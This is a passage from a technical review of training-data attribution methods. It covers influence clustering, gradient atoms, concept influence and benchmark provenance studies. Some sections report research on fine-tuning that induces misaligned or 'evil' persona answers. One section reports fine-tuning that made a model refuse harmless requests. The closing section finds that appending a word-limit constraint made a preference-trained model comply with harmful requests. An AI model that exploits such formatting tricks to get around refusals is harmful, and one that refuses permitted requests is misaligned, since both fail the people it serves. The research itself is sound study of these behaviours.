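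Other groups may show little more than which label the model confused with which. For a classifier's last layer, the dot product of two loss gradients is

```
(y − p)·(y' − p')  ×  x·x'
```

where y is the correct label, p the predicted probabilities, and x the model's internal representation of the example. Examples with the same correct label and the same wrong prediction therefore tend to end up together. On news articles in four categories, one group consisted of 45 business stories that the model had all classified as world news. A simple table of correct labels against predictions would have found much of this group too. For a language model, prompts may similarly end up together because the researcher measured them on the same completion.

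### Susceptibility clusters in language models

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped predictions by how a model's parts respond to them. They used the 14-million-parameter language model Pythia-14M and 780,000 examples, each consisting of a token and the text before it. For every example, they computed a susceptibility for each attention head (a part of the model that moves information between positions in the text). The susceptibility estimates how the head would respond if that token in that context had slightly more weight in the training data.

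The method samples many parameter settings near the trained model and measures how changes in the overall loss caused by one head vary with the loss on a particular token. The result is a table with one row per example and one column per head. Unlike an influence matrix, it doesn't show which training documents affect which prompts.

Their clustering method doesn't need a preset number of groups. It works as follows:

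1. Scale each column to mean zero and equal variance, then subtract each row's mean, which removes a response common to nearly all examples.
2. Link every example to its 45 nearest neighbours, with more weight for closer ones.
3. Pick a random example and rank others by how often a random walk that keeps returning to it would visit them.
4. Cut the ranking where the group above the cut has the lowest conductance, which is the link weight leaving the group divided by the total link weight of its members.
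5. Reject groups of fewer than 20 examples and groups that merge into the dense centre of the data. Remove the examples already covered and repeat.

In the refusal network above, the pair P1 and P2 has a conductance of 0.48/2.48, or 0.19, while P1 alone has a conductance of 1. The method can also leave some examples ungrouped, whereas k-means must assign each one to a group.

Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters, many of which grouped tokens by function. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used for formatting. One cluster contained different letters used as variable names after a multiplication sign, and another contained "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

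The clusters also remained well separated when Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities in larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. Random groups had a conductance of about 1, where lower values mean better separation. But clustering the larger models' susceptibilities directly gave only 241 to 358 groups, possibly because the estimates were noisier. Most of the patterns concern grammar, punctuation, code or mathematics. The results show that a model's responses can reveal groups that shared wording would miss, but not whether this works for a disposition such as flattery.

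### Grouping documents by their gradients

The same methods can group documents by comparing the columns of an influence matrix. In the refusal example, the columns are (4, 4, −4, −4) for document 1, (1, 1, 1, 1) for document 2 and (2, 2, 0, 0) for document 4. Document 4 has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the other two, so it fits equally well with either. Its column is a quarter of document 1's plus document 2's, so grouping it with only one of them would hide what it shares with the other.

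Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, allows for such overlaps. He fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, an open language model, on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses, using a method that trains only 2.2 million added parameters. He then looked for groups of documents without choosing any prompts or behaviours in advance:

1. Compute the loss gradient of each document.
2. Use EK-FAC to reduce each gradient to 6,800 numbers, and rescale them so that directions of high curvature don't dominate.
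3. Scale every reduced gradient to length 1.
4. Find 500 directions, called atoms, such that a weighted sum of a few atoms approximates each gradient. A penalty on the weights keeps most of them at zero.
5. Give each atom a coherence score, which is the average cosine between the original gradients of its 20 most strongly associated documents.
6. Convert selected atoms back into changes to the model's parameters, and test what those changes do.

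Only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, and five were above 0.5. Those five covered short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. The atoms corresponded to types of task rather than topics, so questions about history and science could share an atom if they needed the same kind of answer. Since most of the highest-scoring tasks have short, formulaic answers, response length and format may explain part of their coherence.

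The penalty controls how specific the atoms are. With a penalty of 0.01, a typical atom included about 2,500 documents and mixed unrelated tasks. At 0.1, the setting Rosser used, it included about 100 documents. At 1.0, every weight was zero.

Rosser then added or subtracted five atoms at five different strengths. He tested each version of the model on 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour in question. The table gives the highest and lowest rates across all ten versions for each atom:

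| Behaviour | Coherence | Original rate | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is strong evidence that this atom affects the behaviour. The drops are harder to interpret because almost any large enough change to a model can break a specific format, and Rosser doesn't report a comparison with random changes of the same size. At high strengths, the yes-or-no atom made the model incoherent. An atom's coherence score was a poor guide to whether it would work, since the bulleted-list atom had one of the lowest scores of the five. The third behaviour, which Rosser calls "systematic refusal", is replying "Please provide the input"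 to an incomplete request, not declining a harmful one.

Atoms describe how documents change the parameters, so connecting them to a disposition takes another step. For each atom, a researcher can add up its documents' influence scores on each group of prompts and look for totals with opposite signs. Because an atom's sign is arbitrary and a document's weight on it can be negative, the researcher should total the documents with positive weights separately from those with negative weights.

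These totals are estimates, because the combined effect of similar documents may differ from the sum of their individual effects. *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared choosing training data by individual influence with choosing it by combined influence. The two selections diverged after only about a hundred documents.

### Grouping documents by concepts

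In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) grouped documents by content instead of gradients. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another model's internal activity with only a few active features at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject or style. Each feature's group contains the documents that activate it above a threshold, so groups can overlap. A group's influence is the sum of its documents' influences.

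Concept Influence also changes what the influence scores measure. It starts from how strongly the model's internal activity points in a chosen direction, such as one associated with an "evil" persona, whereas ordinary influence functions usually start from the probability of a particular response. The rest of the formula is the same, apart from the sign convention. On three of four fine-tuning datasets, the resulting scores correlated only 0.37 to 0.45 with ordinary influence scores.

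Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, another open language model, on a mixture of normal and misaligned opinions. The model's answer to a question about getting revenge recommended violence but also mentioned identity checks and privacy. When ordinary influence scores were used to explain this answer, the top groups of training examples concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. With Concept Influence, the top groups concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of their influence came from misaligned examples.

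This is one selected answer, but Kowal and colleagues also removed whole groups and retrained the model. Removing the groups ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced the "evil" trait more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence. The advantage was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data, so it is weaker evidence about small, targeted removals.

The top fifth of the groups under Concept Influence contained 70% of the training examples, compared with about 50% under ordinary influence. Kowal and colleagues take this as a sign that influence is concentrated in fewer concepts, but it could also mean that the highest-ranked groups were larger. Ranking groups by total influence favours large ones, and long documents may join more groups because they have more chances to activate a feature. Reporting the average influence per document as well as the total would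 help distinguish these explanations.

The autoencoder came from a Gemma model rather than the fine-tuned Qwen model. The groups therefore describe what the documents are about, not whether they affect Qwen similarly. A group about crime could contain some documents that raise a disposition and others that lower it, and adding up their scores would hide this, just as averaging over prompts does.

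### Choosing the number of groups

K-means returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, even from pure noise. Researchers often use the silhouette score to choose the number of groups. For each prompt, a is the average distance to the rest of its group, and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so it is close to 1 for a prompt in a clear group and close to 0 for a prompt on the border between groups.

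The grouping with the highest silhouette score may be too coarse to be useful. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) groups tasks by the parts of a model they activate, and its silhouette score peaked at two groups, which separated formal tasks from the rest. The paper reports five groups instead, because that was the finest division that stayed stable across nine models. Even then, one task on common-sense questions was grouped with seven different sets of tasks across the nine models, so its place in any single grouping would mean little.

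Researchers can also choose the number of groups by testing how well the groups predict scores. They split the documents in half and group the prompts using only the scores for one half. For the other half, they predict each prompt's scores from the average scores of the other prompts in its group. Having too few groups mixes unlike prompts, while having too many leaves too few prompts in each average for it to be reliable. The best number of groups is the one that gives the most accurate predictions, provided they are also clearly better than predictions from groups made with shuffled scores. Near-copies of a document should stay in the same half, and using a second training run for the scores to be predicted guards against errors that similar prompts share.

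### Length, overlap and topic

Some groups reflect only the size of the gradients or the length of the text. With Euclidean distance, for example, prompts can end up together just because their rows are short. Researchers can check for this by trying to predict each prompt's group from its row length, gradient length and completion length alone. If the predictions are accurate, they should scale the rows to length 1 and group them again. Completion length can also affect a gradient's direction, so they should also repeat the grouping on prompts with completions of similar length.

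If every prompt uses the same refusal as its completion, the rows may share a large common part that hides smaller differences. Subtracting the average row removes this common part but can create false reversals, as can subtracting each row's own mean. For example, the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6, and both documents raise the behaviour on both prompts. Subtracting their average, (2, 2), gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have a cosine of −1. The subtracted rows can help to find groups, but any claim about reversals should use the original scores.

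Other prompts belong to several groups. Nitroglycerin is both an explosive and a heart medicine, so a question about it might have the row (0, 1, 0, 1), midway between the explosives and medical rows. The question is equally far from both groups by Euclidean distance, but its cosine similarity is higher with the explosives prompts (0.46) than with the medical ones (0.17). Fitting the row as a weighted sum of the two group averages instead gives each a weight of one half. If many prompts have such mixed weights, the weights describe them better than separate groups do.

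Overlap also complicates comparisons between methods. Gordon and colleagues found matching sparse-autoencoder features for 50.8% of their clusters. They warn against reading too much into this figure, because an example can activate several features but can belong to only one of their clusters.

Finally, the groups may just repeat topic labels that were available from the start, though the evidence is mixed. In *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026), which groups training examples by gradient, 82% of 400 sampled examples matched the main task category of their cluster. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the same examples were used to choose the categories and to test them. *GradientSpace* (2025) found clusters that mixed subject labels, such as finance and code.

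Gradient clustering can also recover differences other than topic. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that clusters of training examples written by several teacher models identified the teacher with an F1 score of 98.7%. Using data with a known difference is a good way to test a clustering method, but success doesn't show that the groups it finds in other data are equally real.

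Influence groups that match topic labels can still be correct. In the refusal example, the correct groups are two topics, explosives and medicines. Researchers can compare the influence groups with the same number of groups based on topic, or on fixed combinations of topic and format, by testing how well each grouping predicts scores on documents they set aside. If the topic groups predict equally well, they are the better choice, because anyone can assign a new prompt to a topic without computing its influence scores.

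## Training data that helps one benchmark and hurts another

Researchers can also use corpus topics to look for opposite effects on a much larger scale, by finding which kinds of document help a model on one benchmark and hurt it on another. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) did this for OLMo 3 7B and four multiple-choice benchmarks. Benchmarks measure abilities rather than dispositions, but the study covers far more of a model's original training data than any experiment on refusal or flattery described so far.

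### Averaging over corpus bins

After removing duplicates, Matlin and colleagues had about 1.26 billion training documents. They used classifiers to assign each web page and PDF one of 24 topics, such as literature or health, and one of 24 formats, such as news article or customer support. This gave 576 bins, one for each combination of topic and format. They left out specialised collections of code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia pages, which the categories were not designed for. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, or 5.7 million in all.

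They computed the scores with TrackStar, the compressed-gradient method:

1. Average the gradients of all the questions in a benchmark.
2. Compress each document's gradient, scale it to length 1, and take its dot product with the benchmark's average gradient.
3. Average these scores over the documents in each bin.
4. For each benchmark, subtract the mean of the 576 bin scores and divide by their standard deviation. This gives a z-score.

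The result is a table with 576 rows and four columns. The whole project took about 37,000 hours on H200 GPUs, more than half of them spent computing the document gradients.

Averaging over up to 10,000 documents cancels out much of the noise in individual TrackStar scores, but not errors that similar documents in a bin share.

Sampling the bins equally means that a bin's score describes its average document rather than the bin's total contribution to the model, which also depends on how many documents the bin contains.

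### A bin with opposite scores

The most extreme result is for literature in customer-support format. These texts average 245 words, and Matlin and colleagues describe them as book-club questions and answers. The bin has the highest score for SocialIQA, which tests common sense about social situations, but negative scores for ARC-Challenge, a set of science problems, and for two parts of MMLU, a large collection of questions on academic subjects. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows the correlations without this bin.

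| Benchmark | Questions | Bin's z-score | Correlation with SocialIQA | Correlation without the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 10,000 | +16.0 | | |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 3,077 | −7.31 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | −1.92 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| MMLU STEM | 3,018 | −5.75 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Matlin and colleagues treat each benchmark's 576 scores as a profile and conclude that SocialIQA draws on different data from the other three. They argue from the low correlations that this difference doesn't depend on one bin. However, SocialIQA's z-score in this bin is 16.0, and its square, 256, is 44% of the total, since the squares of 576 z-scores add up to 576. The correlation between two profiles is the average product of their z-scores. MMLU Social Sciences has a z-score of −7.31 in this bin, so the bin alone contributes 16.0 × (−7.31) / 576, or −0.20, to its correlation with SocialIQA.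 Without the bin, all three correlations would be about 0.36.

The paper gives the correlations among the other three benchmarks as 0.76 to 0.86 in the main text but as 0.53 to 0.86 in two figure captions. The wider range is probably correct. According to the appendix, these correlations average 0.52 more than SocialIQA's correlations with the three benchmarks. SocialIQA's average is 0.12, so the other average must be about 0.64. An average that low is impossible if all three correlations are at least 0.76, but it fits values of about 0.53, 0.54 and 0.86.

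SocialIQA still differs from the other benchmarks, but much less than in the headline figures. Without the extreme bin, its correlations are about 0.36, and the lowest correlation among the others is about 0.53.

The same bin also accounts for most of the contrast for literature as a whole. Averaged over all 24 formats, literature scores 0.91 higher for SocialIQA than for ARC-Challenge, and the customer-support bin contributes (16.0 + 1.92) / 24, or 0.75, of that difference. Technical documentation is better evidence of a broad difference. Averaged over all topics, it scores 0.44 for SocialIQA and 1.97 to 2.40 for the other three benchmarks, and these averages don't include the literature customer-support bin.

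The bin also contains only about 34,000 documents and less than 0.001% of the tokens in the classified corpus. When Matlin and colleagues weighted bins by token count, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from technical and tutorial texts.

### What a negative score means

A z-score of −7.31 means that the bin is 7.31 standard deviations below the average bin. Standardising can turn a positive raw score negative, but here that would require the average bin to be more than 7.31 standard deviations above zero, and Matlin and colleagues describe the scores as centred near zero. The raw scores for both parts of MMLU are therefore almost certainly negative, and the one for ARC-Challenge probably is too. A z-score of −0.3 would be much weaker evidence that the raw score was negative.

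*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the project page for the version accepted at a conference, explains that "suppressive" means only that a bin's gradients oppose the benchmark's. The page lists the table of bin scores as awaiting release, so other researchers cannot yet use it to check the raw signs.

Even if the raw signs are as they appear, a bin's average scores can have opposite signs on two benchmarks when no single document's scores do. Suppose a bin contains two documents. One scores +4 on SocialIQA and 0 on MMLU, and the other scores 0 on SocialIQA and −4 on MMLU. The bin averages +2 on SocialIQA and −2 on MMLU.

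Averaging can also hide opposite effects within a benchmark. The score of +16.0 summarises 100 million pairs, formed from 10,000 documents and 10,000 questions. The bin might help with questions about people's feelings and hurt on questions about what they will do next, and the average would not show it. Matlin and colleagues averaged the question gradients first, so they never computed the individual scores. They could still do so from the stored document gradients, which take up only about 44 GB.

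Matlin and colleagues found positive scores for the literature bin on all six of their main additional tests. These included MMLU questions on morality and the humanities, so the format of MMLU questions can't fully explain the bin's negative scores elsewhere. The bin also ranked first for a set of questions about justice, but the model answered only 43% of them correctly, and guessing would get 50%. A high score therefore doesn't show that the documents taught the model to do a task well.

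### Splitting questions by whether the model was right

Matlin and colleagues made one division within each benchmark, between questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. They computed the bins' scores separately for the two groups and subtracted the second score from the first. For the literature bin, the results were:

| Benchmark | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
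|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +17.6 | +4.5 | +13.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.8 | −6.8 | +6.0 |

This was the largest positive difference of any bin on both benchmarks, which Matlin and colleagues class as reasoning tests. On the two MMLU benchmarks, which they class as knowledge tests, the same bin had the largest negative difference, about −2.2 on each. They interpret this to mean that the same text supports correct reasoning but is associated with errors in factual recall.

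The ARC-Challenge row shows why this is too strong. The bin's score is negative for both right and wrong answers, and the difference is positive only because the score is less negative on questions the model got right. The bin's score doesn't change sign between right and wrong answers on either benchmark in the table. The average can still mislead, because ARC-Challenge's overall score of −1.92 hides a much lower score on the questions the model got wrong.

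A negative difference doesn't show that the documents cause errors either. The study pairs each question with its correct answer, so a positive score on a question the model got wrong means the documents made the right answer more likely, but not likely enough for the model to choose it. On MMLU, the negative difference means the bin supports the right answer less, or opposes it more, on questions the model gets right than on questions it gets wrong.

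Standardising also complicates the comparison, because the same raw score can give different z-scores if each group has its own standard deviation, as the paper's notation suggests. With a mean of zero, a raw score of 4 gives a z-score of 4 if the standard deviation is 1, but a z-score of 2 if the standard deviation is 2. The group of wrong answers is smaller, so its average gradient is noisier, which could widen the spread of its bin scores and shrink its z-scores. That might account for some of the drop from 17.6 to 4.5 on SocialIQA. This explanation fits ARC-Challenge less well, because the wrong answers there have the more extreme score.

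### Making the model forget the documents

Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning to test whether high-scoring documents matter. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. They trained a small set of added parameters to make chosen documents less likely while keeping other documents likely. They stopped training once the model predicted the chosen documents as poorly as the original model predicted shuffled versions of them.

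For each of the 24 topics, they made the model forget the 200 documents with the highest influence on a benchmark. As a control, they made it forget 200 random documents from the same topic. They repeated both with three random seeds, giving 72 pairs per benchmark. The table shows the median extra loss of accuracy from forgetting the high-scoring documents, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Extra loss | 95% interval |
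|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The result is clear for SocialIQA, where the original accuracy was 80%. For MMLU STEM, the effect was significant in one statistical test but not in another. The effect was not significant for MMLU Social Sciences, and on ARC-Challenge the random documents did slightly more damage.

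These tests support the positive scores for SocialIQA, but they don't test the opposite effects. Matlin and colleagues selected documents by topic, so they did not make the model forget the literature bin by itself. They leave unlearning of single bins to future work. A direct test would make the model forget only the literature bin and check whether accuracy falls on SocialIQA and rises on MMLU.

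In another experiment, forgetting documents about social life reduced accuracy by 24 percentage points on questions about hints, social blunders and the motives behind odd remarks, while forgetting science documents reduced it by less than one point. Of the 24 topics, social life did the most damage when forgotten, but it ranked only near the middle by influence score. Overall, the influence ranking gave almost no information about which topics would do the most damage.

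Unlearning also has side effects. In a separate experiment with 2,000 documents at a time, forgetting random documents from the whole corpus did about as much damage as forgetting a typical single topic, or more. A loss of accuracy is therefore meaningful only when compared with a control like the one in the table.

### Questions that need the same procedure

In an earlier study, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) kept the scores for each question separate. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million training documents, each 512 tokens long, for each of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored the documents against 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, and added 20 control questions that looked similar but contained their own answers.

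Each model's reasoning questions covered two tasks, with 20 questions per task. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations. Ruis and colleagues measured influence on the whole written solution, then correlated the 5 million scores between every pair of questions.

For the smaller model, the correlation averaged 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual questions. For the larger model, it averaged 0.16 between linear equations and 0.03 between factual questions. Questions from different reasoning tasks were mostly uncorrelated. With 5 million documents, even a correlation of 0.001 would be statistically significant, so the size of the correlations matters more than their p-values.

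To judge whether a correlation was high, Ruis and colleagues compared it with the highest one between that type of question and questions of other kinds. The table counts the pairs above this level:

| Questions | Model | Pairs above the comparison level | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
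| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |

"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" concludes that influential documents often contain procedural knowledge, which shows how to solve a type of problem and so helps with many versions of it. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that gave the method in code or mathematics. The full answer to a factual question appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

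Formatting explains part of the correlations. Two slope solutions by the larger model that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89, while two by the smaller model that had the same answer but different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55. Even the questions about the chemical symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both answers were short and used quotation marks. Ruis and colleagues accept that superficial similarities can explain most of the result for linear equations. For slopes, a matched control question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real ones, so similar subject matter and wording in the prompt are not enough to produce a high correlation. But the control's solution was also much shorter, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of the procedure from that of the answer's layout.

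These correlations show how much of the squared influence would remain after averaging over similar questions. If the 20 rows have equal lengths and means near zero, about 35% remains for an average correlation of 0.32, 20% for 0.16 and 11% for 0.06. With uncorrelated rows, 5% would remain. So averaging could lose most of the squared influence even for questions that differ only in their numbers, though noise in the scores probably accounts for some of the loss.

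Ruis and colleagues found that code was over-represented among the documents with both the most positive and the most negative scores for reasoning, much as Lee and colleagues found worked examples at both extremes. Code could therefore help reasoning on average while some code hurts it. Ruis and colleagues did not count the documents that had opposite effects on different questions.

Attribution scores for the same questions also differed greatly between the two models. Across 36 shared prompts, the average correlation between the models' scores was 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium that both models answered in the same words. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model relies on very different data. Estimation error or differences between training runs could also explain the low correlations, and the researchers did not repeat the analysis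 on a second model of the same size.

### What later studies add

Like Ruis and colleagues, Matlin and colleagues took document gradients from the base model and question gradients from the version trained to follow instructions. But they averaged over questions first, so their results can't show whether two questions that need the same procedure share influences. The results do suggest that "reasoning" is too broad a category to have a single source. ARC-Challenge and SocialIQA both test reasoning, yet ARC-Challenge's profile is closer to those of the MMLU knowledge tests. That fits the lack of correlation between different reasoning tasks in the earlier study.

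Training experiments give less direct support for the idea that models learn reusable procedures. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training a model first on abstract data generated by simple algorithms improves its later training on language, code and mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) finds that particular kinds of such data improve particular reasoning skills. Both studies changed the training data and measured the result, which is stronger evidence of cause than an influence score. But they use "procedural" to mean generated by an algorithm, while Ruis and colleagues use it for ordinary documents that explain or apply a method. The experiments therefore don't test whether the documents Ruis and colleagues identified are the ones that teach models these procedures.

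## Whether one behaviour draws on the same data across prompts

A behaviour such as refusal could depend on one set of documents that makes it more likely on every prompt, or on several sets that each affect different prompts. In the first case, averaging scores over prompts loses little information. Few researchers have analysed a full influence matrix for a behaviour of this kind, so most of the evidence comes from comparing a few groups of prompts.

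### One ranking for three kinds of question

The best evidence for a shared source comes from the career-advice experiments of Paulo and colleagues. Removing the examples with the highest averaged scores lowered misalignment, and removing those with the lowest raised it. The 44 test questions cover persona and worldview (such as what the model would do as ruler of the world), everyday life (such as how to make money quickly or keep a neighbour off the lawn), and safety (such as how to put out a pan of burning oil). The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers most often to the safety questions.

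In an appendix, Paulo and colleagues recomputed the scores from 22 or 36 of the 44 questions. They sorted the training examples into ten bins by score, trained a model on each bin and tested it on all 44 questions. For bad advice about careers, cars and education, the relationship between bin and misalignment was very similar to the one they found using scores from all 44. They then computed scores from just one of three groups of questions. These scores also predicted misalignment on the other two groups, and scores from the matching group predicted it only slightly better.

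The single-group test is more informative because a ranking based on safety questions alone would work badly on persona questions if many examples raised misalignment on safety questions and lowered it on persona questions. If the 22 questions came from all three groups, their average row would resemble the average for all 44 even if there were many such opposite effects. Paulo and colleagues also trained 12 models for each filtering experiment, with different starting points and data orders, so the agreement between groups is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

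Still, a ranking can work well across groups even when a fair number of examples have opposite effects. Suppose the examples' true scores on two groups of questions are normally distributed around zero, with correlation ρ. Selecting examples by their first-group scores then changes behaviour on the second group ρ times as much as selecting them by their second-group scores. The share of examples whose two scores have opposite signs is arccos(ρ)/π.

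| Correlation between groups | Effect compared with the matching ranking | Examples with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 14% |

If the correlation were 0.9, the matching ranking would be only slightly better, but one example in seven would still reverse sign. Most of those examples would have small effects.

Filtering by averaged score cannot single out training examples that have opposite effects on different groups of prompts. An example that scores +4 on one group and −4 on another ranks in the middle, so it stays in the data whether the researcher removes the top fifth or the bottom fifth. Training on a middle bin would include it, but the researcher could not use the overall misalignment rate to tell it apart from an example with no effect.

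The training data are also very uniform. Every example in the career dataset is a question about work followed by bad advice, so the examples differ mainly in how bad the advice is. One of the highest-scoring answers tells an aspiring programmer to get a certificate in typewriting, while one of the lowest-scoring recommends a beginner's Excel class to a business analyst with nine years' experience. Influence scores correlated moderately with a model's ratings of how wrong and how overconfident the answers were. Blatantly bad advice could easily raise misalignment on every kind of question, in which case the same ranking would work for all of them. In data that mix refusals, stories, medical answers and code, a document has many more ways to have opposite effects on different prompts.

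Some of the ranking may reflect how strongly each example teaches the model to give bad advice. Models trained on only the lowest-scoring fifth of the examples gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

### Refusal on harmful and harmless requests

Refusal is a harder test because a good assistant should refuse some requests and answer others. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes the effects of 200 fine-tuning examples on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Half are harmful requests with refusals, and the rest are harmless requests with helpful answers. The method fits a regression that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from 75 sparse-autoencoder features of a prompt. It then takes one training step on an example and estimates how the regression weights change. The example's score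 is positive if the weights move further in the direction they already point, which does not necessarily mean more refusal.

The researchers scored all 200 examples on three sets of prompts. The rankings from the two sets that contained only harmful prompts had a correlation of 0.86 and shared 40 of their top 50 examples. The correlation fell to between 0.63 and 0.72 when either ranking was compared with the one from the third set, in which half the prompts were harmless.

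This drop suggests that different examples matter once harmless prompts are included, but 0.86 is a poor baseline. It compares two harmful sets, one with 5,326 prompts and one with 3,986, which is smaller because the researchers left out some refused prompts to balance refusals and answers. The counts suggest that the larger set contains almost all of the smaller one, so the ranking changed noticeably when about a quarter of the prompts were left out. Results were much less stable with random sets of 2,000 harmful prompts. The refusal examples scored higher on average than the harmless ones in some of these sets and lower in others. Some of the drop to 0.63 could therefore come from changing the prompts, whether or not the new ones are harmless.

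The overlap between sets also has the opposite effect, since half of the mixed set consists of harmful prompts and some agreement is built in. Suppose the scores were plain averages, with one row for harmful prompts and an equally long row for harmless ones. If these rows have a correlation of r, then the correlation between the harmful row and the average of both is

```
√((1 + r) / 2)
```

Values of 0.63 to 0.72 would correspond to r between about −0.2 and 0.04, so the rows for harmful and harmless prompts could be almost unrelated and still produce the reported figures. This is only a rough guide because the actual scores come from a regression.

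One example in the study also had mixed effects. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog moved the weight for violent scenes towards refusal by 0.30, but moved the weight for copyright-permission requests towards compliance by 0.13. This resembles a reversal, although a feature's weight is not the model's behaviour on a prompt. The regression is also weak. It predicted refusals on the mixed set with 70% accuracy, while always predicting an answer would have been 68% accurate.

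Retraining produced effects in the same direction on both kinds of request. The researchers tested each model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The published accuracy and precision give these counts:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Without 34 selected refusals | 96 | 28 |

Fine-tuning raised refusal on harmless requests by 34 percentage points, although half of the training examples showed the model answering such requests. The researchers removed 34 examples of refusing harmful requests, each of which mainly affected features that didn't fit the request. This hardly changed refusal on harmful prompts but reduced it on harmless ones. If that result holds up, the effect of these examples differs in size between the two kinds of prompt but doesn't change direction. However,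 the researchers trained each model only once and didn't test whether removing 34 random refusals would have the same effect.

### Influence that stays within a topic

*Small edits, large models* gives a clearer case of documents that matter for some prompts and hardly at all for others. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 236 Wikipedia passages, half written by volunteers who campaign for animal welfare and half chosen at random. They used MAGIC to score every passage against 80 queries about animal welfare and 90 general queries about the same companies, politicians and other subjects. An animal-welfare query might ask about a supermarket's policy on cage-free eggs, while a general one might ask how many stores it has.

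They repeated this with five orders of the training data. For the animal-welfare queries, all ten of the most influential passages came from the volunteers every time. For the general queries, only four to six of the ten came from the volunteers, about as many as expected by chance. The difference in average influence between the volunteers' passages and the random ones was 6 to 30 times larger for the animal-welfare queries than for the general queries.

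On general queries, the volunteers' passages had effects close to zero, not negative. They behave like document 4 in the refusal example, which raises refusal on explosives prompts and has no effect on medical ones. Averaging over both sets of queries would roughly halve these passages' advantage over the random ones but wouldn't cancel it.

The random passages are a weak control because they are unrelated to the companies or to animals. A second experiment instead compared animal-welfare sections with other sections of the same articles. With TrackStar and a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, animal-welfare sections made up 67% of the top ten results for animal-welfare queries and 49% for general queries.

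The study measures how well the model predicts text, not what opinions it expresses. Many of the animal-welfare queries contain the words "animal welfare", so passages on the subject could score highly just by making those words more likely. Kowal and colleagues warn that scores based on a single piece of text tend to favour similar wording. Influence can also divide by things other than topic, and Rosser's Gradient Atoms mostly grouped documents by type of task.

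### Harmful answers that need a formatting constraint

Training can change how a model responds to one wording of a harmful request but not another. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines a case in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. After fine-tuning, the model refused harmful requests, such as one to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. It then went through preference training, which teaches a model to favour the accepted response over the rejected one in each pair. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)".

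Goodfire found the same pattern across 120 prompts from real conversations, generating 100 responses to each. The rate of harmful responses rose sharply after preference training, but only when the prompt included a constraint on format or style. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

An average over harmful requests with and without constraints would understate this change. The two kinds of request may still depend on the same data, because a compliance rate near zero can barely move even when its log-odds rise substantially. Suppose training raises the log-odds of compliance by 3 on both kinds of request. A compliance rate of 0.1% would rise only to about 2%, while a rate of 10% would rise to about 69%. The same training pairs could therefore have equal effects in log-odds but seem to matter only when there is a constraint.

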